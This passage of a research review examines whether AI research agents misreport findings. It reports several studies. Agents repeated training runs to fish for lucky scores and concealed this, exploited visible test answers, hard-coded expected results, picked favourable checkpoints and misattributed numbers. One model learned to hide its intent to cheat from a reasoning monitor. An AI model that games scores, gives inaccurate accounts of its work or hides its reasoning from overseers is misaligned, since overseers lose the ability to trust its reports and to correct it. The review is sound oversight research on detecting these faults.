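In the tests so far, a person supplied the bias, but in InnovationEval the research group Epoch AI asked only for a better method. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a technique that beat a strong baseline in the later stages of training a language model. The researchers then compared the gains with those of a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen.

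Both agents had trouble making progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up, but its technique brought none. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% when the researchers counted only the legitimate part of the improvement and allowed for Sol's slower training.

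Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs in passing, and only for some metrics, while Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the agents' techniques at length without making clear that these techniques were unhelpful, already known or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published human method. Its write-up did not mention that method, although Astra had searched the starting code for the method's name.

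InnovationEval is good evidence that capable agents can select results without being asked to, but it covers only one research problem and a handful of submissions, so it does not show how often they do this.

Project APE, based at the University of Zurich, has produced a larger body of agent-written research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents the project, which uses AI to write complete papers on the effects of public policies. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* points to an analysis of 651 of these papers, which agents wrote without human guidance. The analyst extracted the papers with Claude Code and sent them to OpenAI's models, mainly to study how agents present their findings, though the title also includes the question of whether agents p-hack.

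Finished papers can only partly show whether research agents p-hack. An unusual number of p-values just below 0.05 would suggest p-hacking somewhere in the collection, but readers still couldn't tell which papers were responsible or what their agents had tried and left out. In InnovationEval, the researchers could see the repeated runs because they had the transcripts as well as the write-ups.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared how many statistical models agents planned with how many they ran. Claude Code's plans implied an average of about 20 models per attempt, but it ran about 53, and every attempt exceeded its plan. Codex planned about 19 and ran about 18. Claude Code therefore had many extra results to choose from, but there is little sign that it was looking for significant ones. About 77% of its estimates showed no significant effect, compared with 61% for Codex and 59% for a sample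 of the human teams.

Agents have also corrected themselves in public. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server and reviewed one another's work. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected one of their own claims before publishing the study, often within hours of announcing a result. Nobody had required them to do this. However, other agents could see and check their work, which may not be true for an agent reporting to one busy overseer.

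### Plain error

Many of the wrong numbers that agents report can be explained without a motive. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the verdicts on a benchmark of agent-written papers, criterion by criterion. The papers mostly failed because the text didn't match the code or its numbers couldn't be traced. They almost never failed the criteria meant to catch overt cheating, such as hand-typing results into the code or letting test data leak.

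Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers in their hand-labelled sample were real values from the wrong place, so they see the problem as mainly one of record-keeping. They recommend that agents insert values into the report directly from labelled result files.

That explanation is incomplete without the direction of the errors. An agent that copied numbers at random would report values that were too low about as often as values that were too high. If the errors usually made the agent's method look better, carelessness alone would be an unlikely explanation. The labels in this study separate values from the wrong source from values with no source, but they don't indicate the direction of the errors.

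### Pressure to deliver

Some agents misreport when the task requires something they don't have. The first AI Scientist invented tables of ablation results when its instructions called for ablations it had not run. The InnovationEval agents started repeating runs when their real ideas were failing.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied pressure directly using AgentPressureBench, a set of 34 machine-learning tasks. In each task, the agent trains a model to make predictions from tables, text or images. The agent's workspace contains one set of test data with the correct answers, and the model's score on this set is the public score. A second, private test set stays hidden. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for another improvement, for up to 30 rounds.

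A run counted as exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut instead of improving the model in a way that would carry over to the private set. Of 1,326 runs by 13 agents, 403 (about 30%) were exploitative, and every task had at least one. Agents usually trained the model on the public answers or copied them into its predictions. Neither is likely to be a slip, but a few agents adjusted their settings to suit the public set, a lapse that is also common among people.

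In a small preliminary test with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all ten runs reached a public score of 100%, while average accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%. An accurate plot of the public score would have shown rapid progress to a perfect result.

When the user pushed harder, agents first exploited the answers in round 4 on average, instead of round 20. In a follow-up test, explicitly telling agents not to exploit the answers reduced the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%. General warnings about misleading charts had helped web agents much less, perhaps because an agent can easily obey a ban on copying answers but may not know how to spot a distorted axis.

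The 30% is not an estimate for ordinary research, because the designers left the answers where the agent could read them and had the user care only about the score. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. An overseer can rule out this particular shortcut by keeping the answers where the agent cannot read them.

### Agreement with the user

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Balani and Panda cite earlier work showing that AI assistants change their answers to match a user's stated belief. This happens partly because models are trained on people's preferences between answers, and people sometimes prefer agreement to a correct answer.

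Sycophancy could explain why Claude Code changed its verdicts on the immigration question, and why the model told to be critical dismissed a real effect. It does not explain why Asher's agents refused the most direct request, or why Balani and Panda's model called a weak study a clean null when the user wanted good news. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents a researcher's prior opinion, which changed some of the methods the agents chose but did not meaningfully change their estimates or verdicts. This evidence suggests that telling an agent to look for a particular answer is more dangerous than hinting at what the user believes.

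Neutral wording gives some protection. With the neutral and honest instructions, Balani and Panda's model made a wrong claim in only five of 240 responses, and all five were about the underpowered data.

### Training that rewards a good score

Developers train many models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final accuracy, a lucky run earns the same reward as a real improvement. Over many tasks, such training could teach a model to raise its score by any method that works.

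AgentPressureBench fits this account, because the more capable agents exploited more. After five rounds, the correlation between an agent's rank on private data and its rate of exploitation was 0.77, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97% of its runs, while Llama 3.3 70B never did. If exploitation were due to incompetence, the weaker agents should have done more of it. But the test covers only 13 models from four families, and models in the same family share much of their training. The correlation may therefore reflect differences between companies as much as differences in ability.

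Trying to train the behaviour away can make it harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intent to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intent. The researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

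Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, devised a more direct test with OpenAI of whether training makes models try to satisfy the grader itself. The researchers take copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and train each copy on invented documents about what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user or the law, likes. If copies with more reinforcement learning lean further towards the grader, the training has probably made the model a "reward seeker".

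In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always produce a reward seeker, though one negative result on one model does not refute the original work.

### Why the cause matters to an overseer

Averaging many reports reduces random errors, but not errors that consistently favour the agents' own results. Suppose an overseer reads 25 reports on 25 changes to the recipe, and each reported gain is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The error in the average gain then has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √25, or 0.1 points. If each agent instead reports the best of five seeds, every gain is too high by 0.58 points on average, and averaging more reports does not reduce that bias.

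If the agent also searched for the baseline's luckiest run, both scores would rise by the same amount and the bias would cancel out of the comparison. But an agent trying to beat the baseline has little reason to do that.

An overseer can look for such a bias without knowing its cause by recording, for each wrong number they find, whether the mistake made the agent's result look better or worse. If mistakes were independent and equally likely to go either way, 18 or more out of 20 would favour the agent only about once in 5,000 times. Twelve or more would do so about one time in four, so finding 12 is no cause for suspicion.

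Even if most of an agent's errors make its results look better, that doesn't prove the agent intended them. Honest mistakes also bias the results if the agent keeps only its highest score or rechecks only disappointing results. The overseer has to discount a reported result just as much in either case.

The remedies differ. Inserting numbers directly from result files would prevent copying errors, but it wouldn't stop an agent from reporting only the best of five seeds. A neutral request removes pressure from the user, but InnovationEval's agents selected results without such pressure. If the habit comes from training, an overseer can restrain it with explicit rules but can't assume it is gone.

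### Intent

InnovationEval comes closest to showing what an agent knew. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the transcripts show that both agents recognised this would falsely raise their scores. But Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating deliberately, genuinely confused or behaving incoherently. Fable 5's partial disclosure is hard to reconcile with a careful plan to deceive, but it is also far from an honest account.

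The scores in AgentPressureBench do not distinguish between two explanations for the instruction's effect. The agents may have thought they were allowed to use the answers until someone told them otherwise, or they may have known that the user would object and stopped only when a rule made that objection explicit.

Written reasoning cannot fully settle the matter either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasons need not reflect the process that produced its answer, and the model that Baker and colleagues penalised kept cheating without revealing its intent. An admission like Fable 5's in a transcript gives the overseer good reason to reject the result, but the absence of one is much weaker grounds for accepting it.

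## What have audits of agent-written reports found?

An audit published in October 2026 found that 114 of 135 agent-written papers broke at least one rule of research integrity. The most common fault was that the paper did not match the agent's own code and files. Agents seem to invent numbers much less often than they report real numbers as the wrong result. Most of the models that auditors have tested now have successors, so the failure rates may not hold for current agents.

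### Four faults tested one at a time

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 for four faults, each in a separate experiment. Undark reported that the systems sometimes made up a dataset in this study. The task was to sort sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The researchers invented the task so that it could not have been in either system's training data.

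To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers asked them to pick four of 20 datasets. The datasets ranged from easy to hard but had random five-letter names, and the only clue to their difficulty was the best previous score listed beside each one. The systems tended to pick datasets with high previous scores, or the first few in the list. Because the datasets with high scores were the easy ones, a bar chart of the results could make a method look better than it would on a fair sample. But the systems did not favour the datasets on which their own methods did well, which suggests a poor habit rather than deliberate cherry-picking.

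To test for data leakage, the researchers added the noise mentioned earlier by reversing 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A test score far above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest that a system had used the test labels. Neither system used the test data during training. However, besides making up data, both occasionally used only part of the data provided without saying so in the paper, which can inflate a score as badly as leakage can.

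The researchers found no sign that the systems picked the metric that made their method look best. But the systems' choice depended on the order in which the task listed the metrics, and they sometimes replaced the metric the user had specified. An overseer should therefore check that a plot's vertical axis shows the metric they asked for.

Both systems score their own experiments to decide which ones to report, and the most serious fault was that this scoring used test-set results. It favoured experiments with high test scores even when their training or validation results were weak. Test data used this way are no longer held out, and the reported score is too high for the same reason as the best score from 100 recipe runs. Here the bias comes from the software's design, so developers could remove it by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen.

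Those experiments date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones that the two systems ran on.

### How often papers disagree with the files behind them

Other auditors let agents write complete papers and then compared the papers with the agents' files. An early example is MLR-Bench (2025), a set of 201 open-ended tasks drawn from machine-learning workshops. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, MLR-Bench found "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of the cases inspected, though models have changed a great deal since then.

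Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 39 computer science papers each, with little guidance. Two of the researchers together examined every paper and its files. The reported results did not match the files in 5% of the papers by Codex (using GPT-5.4), 31% of those by Claude Code (using Opus 4.6) and 77% of those by Kimi Code (using K2.5). The rate across all 117 papers was about 38%, but this average is of little use to an overseer because Kimi Code's rate was 15 times Codex's. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

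Codex had the fewest mismatches, but many of its papers were small pilot studies that could not support a firm conclusion. Kimi Code spent the least time, about four hours per paper compared with 13 for Claude Code. Readers could not have told what state the files were in from the writing alone. An automated reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its average for human submissions to ICLR. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average was 0.85 points lower.

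For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets a model run code and use files) on 100 tasks taken from published science. Experts read a sample of the attempts and listed 45 failure patterns. An AI judge with access to each agent's code, logs and data then checked all 800 attempts for these patterns. Some of the patterns can't be detected from the report alone, such as claiming a result that the agent's code does not produce or describing a method that the agent never ran.

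On 50 attempts that experts had labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures they had marked, compared with 64% for a model that read only the transcript. Fei and colleagues conclude that agents cannot check what they wrote against what they found, and that this weakness comes from the models rather than the harnesses. The evidence for the second conclusion is limited, because each model ran in only one harness and six of the eight ran in the same one. Several of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8, now have successors.

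### An audit of 135 follow-up papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit mentioned at the start of this section. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, helped set 15 research problems. For each problem, a scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and stated what it would have to achieve to succeed. The agent received the original paper with its code and data, along with rules of conduct set in advance, including that every number in the paper it wrote must trace to a log entry.

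Nine agents attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times and asked it to review its work. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times on integrity, completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard. No submission passed all three tests, and only 21 passed the integrity test.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity test, out of 15 |
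|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | 0 each |

Several of these models, including the best performer, also have successors now.

The pass rate depends heavily on the rule that a submission must satisfy every integrity criterion. Each submission had about 18 criteria, so an agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of the time. The agents failed about 20% of the individual criteria. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21, and more than three-quarters would still have failed.

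The most common fault, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results (values typed into the code) as computed.

Some agents checked their work, but inadequately. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four components in two settings, but its launch script included them in only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the script's list instead of its original plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. A progress chart based on that checker would have shown 100%. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found inadequate checking of this kind in 58.

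### What the word "fabrication" covers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined this benchmark's verdicts and found poor record-keeping far more often than overt cheating, so rates like these don't necessarily show that agents make up their results. The paper and code disagreed 52% of the time, numbers were not traceable 38% of the time, and agents broke the ban on hard-coded values only 1% of the time. In typical cases, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

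In the hand-labelled sample, 53 numerical claims lacked support. For 47 of them, the annotators found the value in the agent's files, but it referred to something other than what the claim described. Weighting the sample to represent all the claims in the papers gives the "four in five" figure.

| What the paper reported | What the matching value in the files was |
|---|---|
| The proposed encoder's error, 0.045 | The standard deviation of a different run |
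| The proposed method's fidelity, 0.9992 | The fidelity of the baseline |
| An average over three seeds | The result of one seed |
| The error of a control experiment, 0.144 | The error of a different encoder |
| How many times more operations a circuit needed, 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The annotators could not find the other six numbers in the files. Some were quotations from earlier papers, and others appeared to be values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

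The true share of invented numbers could still be higher than this suggests. An agent's files can contain so many values that almost any number matches one of them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported numbers to make sure they were wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. An invented figure of 1.57 could therefore match a timer reading by chance, and the annotators would count it as misattributed rather than invented. The sample also leaves out whole numbers, so it does not cover false statements such as the claim of ten seeds.

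The published rates therefore include more than strict fabrication. Zhang and colleagues call results "fabricated" whenever the numbers in a paper do not match the files, which includes misattributed values, and the 80% from MLR-Bench includes results that were invalid for other reasons. Nobody has yet measured how often agents fabricate values in the strict sense.

A misattributed number can mislead an overseer just as much as an invented one. A bar chart that showed the fidelity of 0.9992 under the new method's name would credit that method with the baseline's performance. An overseer who finds a misattributed value may only need to have the agent redraw the chart, because the correct value may also be in the files, but someone has to do the experiment if no run produced a value.

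### How much the verdict depends on the judge

GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 papers and was also the agent with the best result, so it may have favoured its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to grade 30 of the submissions using the same instructions and criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed. GPT-6 Astra had passed six, one of which Claude Opus 5.5 failed.

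Chance explains little of the disagreement, because each judge was consistent when it regraded the same paper. GPT-6 Astra's integrity verdict varied across its four gradings for only 11 of the 135 submissions. The two judges seem to apply different standards, and no human expert settled the criteria on which they disagreed. Lee and colleagues compared their grading with the scientists' opinions, and it matched all 41 judgements about whether a paper had met its research goal, but they did not ask the scientists about integrity.

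Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. It marked them as failing 8% of integrity criteria, while GPT-6 Astra marked them as failing 17%. This could be favouritism, but the difference between developers was not statistically significant, and the two judges ran in different harnesses. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best marks, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is unlikely to explain all of their lead.

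The figure of 21 out of 135 is only one judge's verdict under a strict rule. The general finding is better supported, since even the lenient judge failed 18 of the 30 papers it graded.

### Honest reports of weak research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of agents' honesty. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, a model that now has successors. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors graded its papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

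The researchers read the agents' code and work records and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper more attractive. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments did not support them. Subagents, which carry out tasks for a main agent, misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work, and it caught all five errors before the final draft. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an openly negative result.

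This is hard to reconcile with the audit of follow-up papers, in which Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity test on all 15 problems. Much of the difference probably comes from what the auditors counted. Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to deceive, while an agent could fail the integrity test through a single careless mismatch between paper and code. The instruction to check subagents may also have helped. Two projects are too few to establish how often an agent misreports.

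The papers were weak for other reasons. The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed. An accurate plot of such a result could still mislead an overseer into abandoning a good idea.

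### Reproducing a hidden figure

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. For each task, the researchers remove one results figure from a paper but leave its caption and the rest of the text. The agent has one hour to run the experiment and draw the figure, using one-seventh of a powerful graphics processor. If the original experiment would take too long, the agent should run a faithful smaller version.

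Claude Opus 4.7 writes the marking criteria for each task without seeing the hidden figure. The judge, GPT-5.5, sees the hidden figure and the agent's figure, code and log, and can rerun the code. It gives equal weight to how closely the agent's figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it acted with integrity. Resemblance counts for only a fifth of the score, so an agent gains little by drawing a convincing copy without doing the experiment.

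The judge agrees only modestly with human experts. Falck and colleagues measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.19 between the judge and a human and 0.30 between two humans. If ties are ignored, the judge and an expert would put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, and two experts would do so about 65% of the time. The researchers chose tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement may be better on ordinary tasks.

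Faraday is a small model, trained using the judge's scores, that directs a coding agent. Its work was compared with that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both since succeeded by newer models. Several of the rival agents' figures came from experiments that did not test what the figures were supposed to show.

In two cases, an agent wrote the expected outcome into the code. One figure was meant to show whether a system could improve itself by searching for better versions of itself, and whether the improvements carried over to other tasks. The agent skipped the search and hard-coded an "improved" version. Another figure was meant to show whether skills that a game-playing system had learned helped with new tasks. The agent, Claude, supplied a ready-made library of skills, including ones that solved those tasks.

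A third figure was supposed to show that a type of neural network could learn to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, the agent using GPT-5.5 used starting values and extra training signals to steer the network towards the right behaviour, then picked a checkpoint that showed the desired result. Faraday's coding agent also tried a shortcut, setting the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

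In the fourth case, the agent using GPT-5.5 mislabelled an axis. The original researchers had trained a model on materials simulated at low temperature and tested it on materials simulated at high temperature. The agent generated its training and test data with the same code, which had no setting for temperature, but it labelled the figure's axis as a change in temperature.

None of these faults would be visible in the image, and replotting the stored values would reproduce each figure, so an overseer would have to compare the code with the caption to find them. "Fabrication" describes them poorly, because the plotted values may all have come from real runs. The figure with the temperature axis is closer to misattribution, since it presents one experiment's results as another's, and choosing the favourable checkpoint is selective reporting.

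These cases do not show how often agents take such shortcuts. Falck and colleagues chose them from the tasks on which Faraday beat its rivals by the widest margins, and they had an interest in showing Faraday at its best. The one-hour limit may also have encouraged shortcuts that an agent with more time would not need.

### Plausible errors in Earth science

In the Replica cases the agent avoided the experiment it was supposed to run, but an agent can also do a real analysis of the right data and still draw the wrong figure. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. Climate data divide the Earth into grid cells, and a cell on the coast may be only partly land. The agent should have weighted each cell by its share of land, but did not. The code ran without an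 error, and the values in the polished figure were within a few per cent of the correct ones.

The agent had the information it needed, and its script had located the variable for the area of each cell. When Zhou's team restricted the same models to a set of tested tools, they solved 82% of tasks at the first attempt, up from about 5%. The comparison covers only seven tasks. An answer also had to match the reference exactly, so some of the answers that failed may have been only slightly wrong.

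Kuznetsov and colleagues also collected 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group operates. In one, an agent calculated future climate change by subtracting a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past climate from observations and a model) from a different model's projection. It should have subtracted that second model's simulation of the past. If a model runs 1°C too warm and projects 2°C of warming, the agent's method gives 3°C. Both datasets were sound, and people caught the mistake only when they reviewed the work.

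In another incident, an agent lost access to one version of a climate model and used a different version instead, which changed what the combined results meant. The agent recorded the switch in its log, but an overseer who saw only the plot would not have known. The researchers selected these incidents from their own systems, so the incidents show what can go wrong but not how often.

### The missing count of misleading plots

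Most of these audits count faults in text and tables, and few examine plots. Alfaqeeh and colleagues extracted numbers from the source text of each paper, so they did not count values that appeared only in images. Zhang and colleagues compared reported numbers with result files. In the audit of follow-up papers, one scientist added a requirement that figures be readable and have suitable labels, but a misleading figure can meet that requirement. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version. Replica examines figures, but its scores measure the quality of a replication, not the share of plots that would mislead a reader.

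None of these audits gives a rate of misleading plots, and the rates for text may be a poor substitute. Plots could contain fewer misattributed values, because a plotting script can read results directly from a file, while an agent may retype them in its prose. But plots can also mislead when all their values are correct, and a count of wrong numbers would miss those plots.

Someone could measure the rate using the 117 papers that Zhang and colleagues released with the code and logs. The papers contain about 380 figures.

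## What can a reviewer see in the paper alone, and what do raw data and logs add?

A reviewer who has only the paper can check whether it contradicts itself, whether its values are possible and whether it leaves out something a reader needs. But the reviewer can't check whether the numbers came from the experiments described, because an invented result can be as consistent as a real one. Raw data and logs let the reviewer check this, unless the agent invented them too.

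### Invented papers in front of AI reviewers

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether papers with no experiments behind them could get past AI reviewers. An agent using GPT-5 received a topic, made up results, drew figures and tables from them and wrote a complete paper. It also followed instructions to make the paper more persuasive, for example by claiming an extraordinary improvement, choosing flattering comparisons or adding precise p-values and error bars. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. They saw only the paper and couldn't run code.

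The researchers had the models score 200 real ICLR submissions, then set the acceptance threshold so that about 32% would pass, matching the conference's acceptance rate. At that threshold, the models accepted 67% of the invented papers that claimed extraordinary gains. Even the least successful strategy, flattering comparisons, got 32% of its papers accepted. The study's headline figure of 82% comes from a slightly lower threshold.

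At least one of the three models raised an integrity concern on 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the strategy. But a model that raised a concern often still gave the paper an accepting score. When the researchers told the models to look for fabrication as part of the review, the models raised more concerns and also accepted more papers.

The researchers also tested how well the models could tell 50 invented papers from 50 real ones. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result came from o3, which caught 82% of the invented papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones.

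Newer models would probably notice more, but they could not have found a mismatch between the plots and the data, because the agent had drawn the plots from the invented data.

### Planted errors

An error that contradicts the rest of the paper is easier to find. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) made a version of each of 60 recent machine-learning papers in which five numbers in the text disagreed with other parts of the paper. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) reviewed the altered and unchanged papers. More than nine in ten reviews of the altered papers quoted at least one of the wrong values, yet the average score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, the scores from two reviews of the same unchanged paper differed by more than that.

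A review that quotes a wrong value may simply be repeating it in a summary, without recognising that it is wrong. The scores were also a poor guide to whether a paper had any evidence. When the researchers removed the experiments section and every table, Opus lowered its score by about 6 points and Haiku did not lower its score. An agent that revises its report until an AI reviewer's score stops rising therefore has little incentive to correct its numbers. An overseer who uses an AI reviewer should read the comments and give the score little weight.

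AI reviewers can find many planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested how well twelve AI reviewing systems found them. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, and a different one found 81% of those in machine-learning papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. Running code helped find numerical errors. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 91% of them, while the same model with similar instructions but no tools found 79%.

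Reviewers have more trouble spotting what a paper leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting text. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Selective reporting leaves a similar gap, because an overseer who is shown only the best run sees no sign of the others.

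The count of 71 also does not include false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The system that caught those errors made 512 comments on the ten papers.

Human reviewers have found a smaller share of planted errors than AI systems have in tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarizes trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third. These trials and the AI tests may differ most in the papers and errors they used, so the results don't show that AI systems review better than people.

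Journals have tried to improve reviewers' performance with training. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed a trial that randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ* to training or a control group. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

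### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues measured how much an agent's logs and code help an auditor detect faults. They used the four faults they had tested for in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selection by test score. For each fault, they assembled 200 examples from the two systems' projects, half of them with the fault. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received rules for detecting the fault and judged the projects once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

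| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Other projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did little better than chance when given only the paper. Adding the files helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. For selection by test score, the share of faulty projects caught rose from 32% to 67%, because the auditor could compare the reported result with all the others.

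Half of the projects in this test were faulty. If only one in ten were, about 11% of the auditor's warnings would be right with the paper alone and about 22% with the files, so most would still be false alarms.

A newer auditor would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. But the test made the auditor's work easier in one respect. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers added them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and edited the logs to match, so the logs openly recorded the fault. An agent trying to hide something might not provide such logs.

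In one of the projects with a made-up dataset, Agent Laboratory reported 66% accuracy. An honest score could reach about 70%, so the number did not look suspicious. Only the log showed that the agent had made up the data, to speed up training or prototyping.

### Asking scientists for raw data

Journals that ask human authors for raw data often don't get them. In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports that he handled 180 manuscripts as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain* between 2017 and 2019. For 41 of them, he asked for the raw data before sending the manuscript to reviewers, usually because the results looked too good. For example, the error bars were very short for so few samples, or a treatment had an enormous effect.

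Of the 41 manuscripts, 21 were withdrawn without the data being provided. Miyakawa received some data for the other 20 but rejected 19 of those manuscripts because the data were insufficient. In seven cases, the data did not match the results in the manuscript. He sent the remaining manuscript to reviewers and later accepted it.

Miyakawa suspects that some of the missing data had never existed, but he can't show how often. Some authors may instead have found it easier to submit to a journal that asked for less, as he had also asked them to correct their statistics where necessary. He had picked out suspicious manuscripts, so the 40 failures out of 41 are weak evidence about ordinary ones. They do show that a request for raw data can stop a doubtful figure before publication, even when nobody can prove what is wrong with it.

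Fourteen of the 40 manuscripts later appeared in other journals. Twelve of these were in journals that required or recommended sharing raw data on request, so Miyakawa wrote to the authors for the data behind one figure. Ten did not answer and one refused. The last sent data for one sample per condition, when there should have been six.

Larger studies also find that authors rarely keep a promise to share data. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, by Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, examined articles published in January 2019 by 333 BioMed Central journals. In 1,792 of these articles, the authors had said they would share their data. metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?* quotes the study as finding that 123 authors, about 7%, provided the data when asked.

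Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, asked clinical researchers whether they were able and willing to share their data. Of the 419 authors they emailed, all of whom had offered data on request, 43 said yes and another 49 said yes with conditions. According to the abstract, 31% of authors "ultimately provided access", but nobody had been asked to send data, and the 31% is the 43 as a share of the 137 who replied. The 43 were about 10% of everyone emailed.

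**Source-data rules** require authors to share the data behind their figures instead of promising to do so later. *Molecular Brain* adopted such a rule for papers from March 2020. Authors must deposit the numbers behind their graphs and statistics, their images of stained tissue, and uncropped images of every blot and gel. They can do this after the journal accepts the paper, but must do it before publication.

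Data-sharing rules depend on enforcement. The journal *PLOS ONE* has required authors to share their data since 2014 and prefers that they use a public repository. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) analysed the data statements of 47,593 papers and found that only about 20% pointed to a repository. More often, authors stated that the data were in the paper or its supplementary files. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* reports on a recent *PLOS Medicine* paper that describes monitoring at most journals as almost non-existent.

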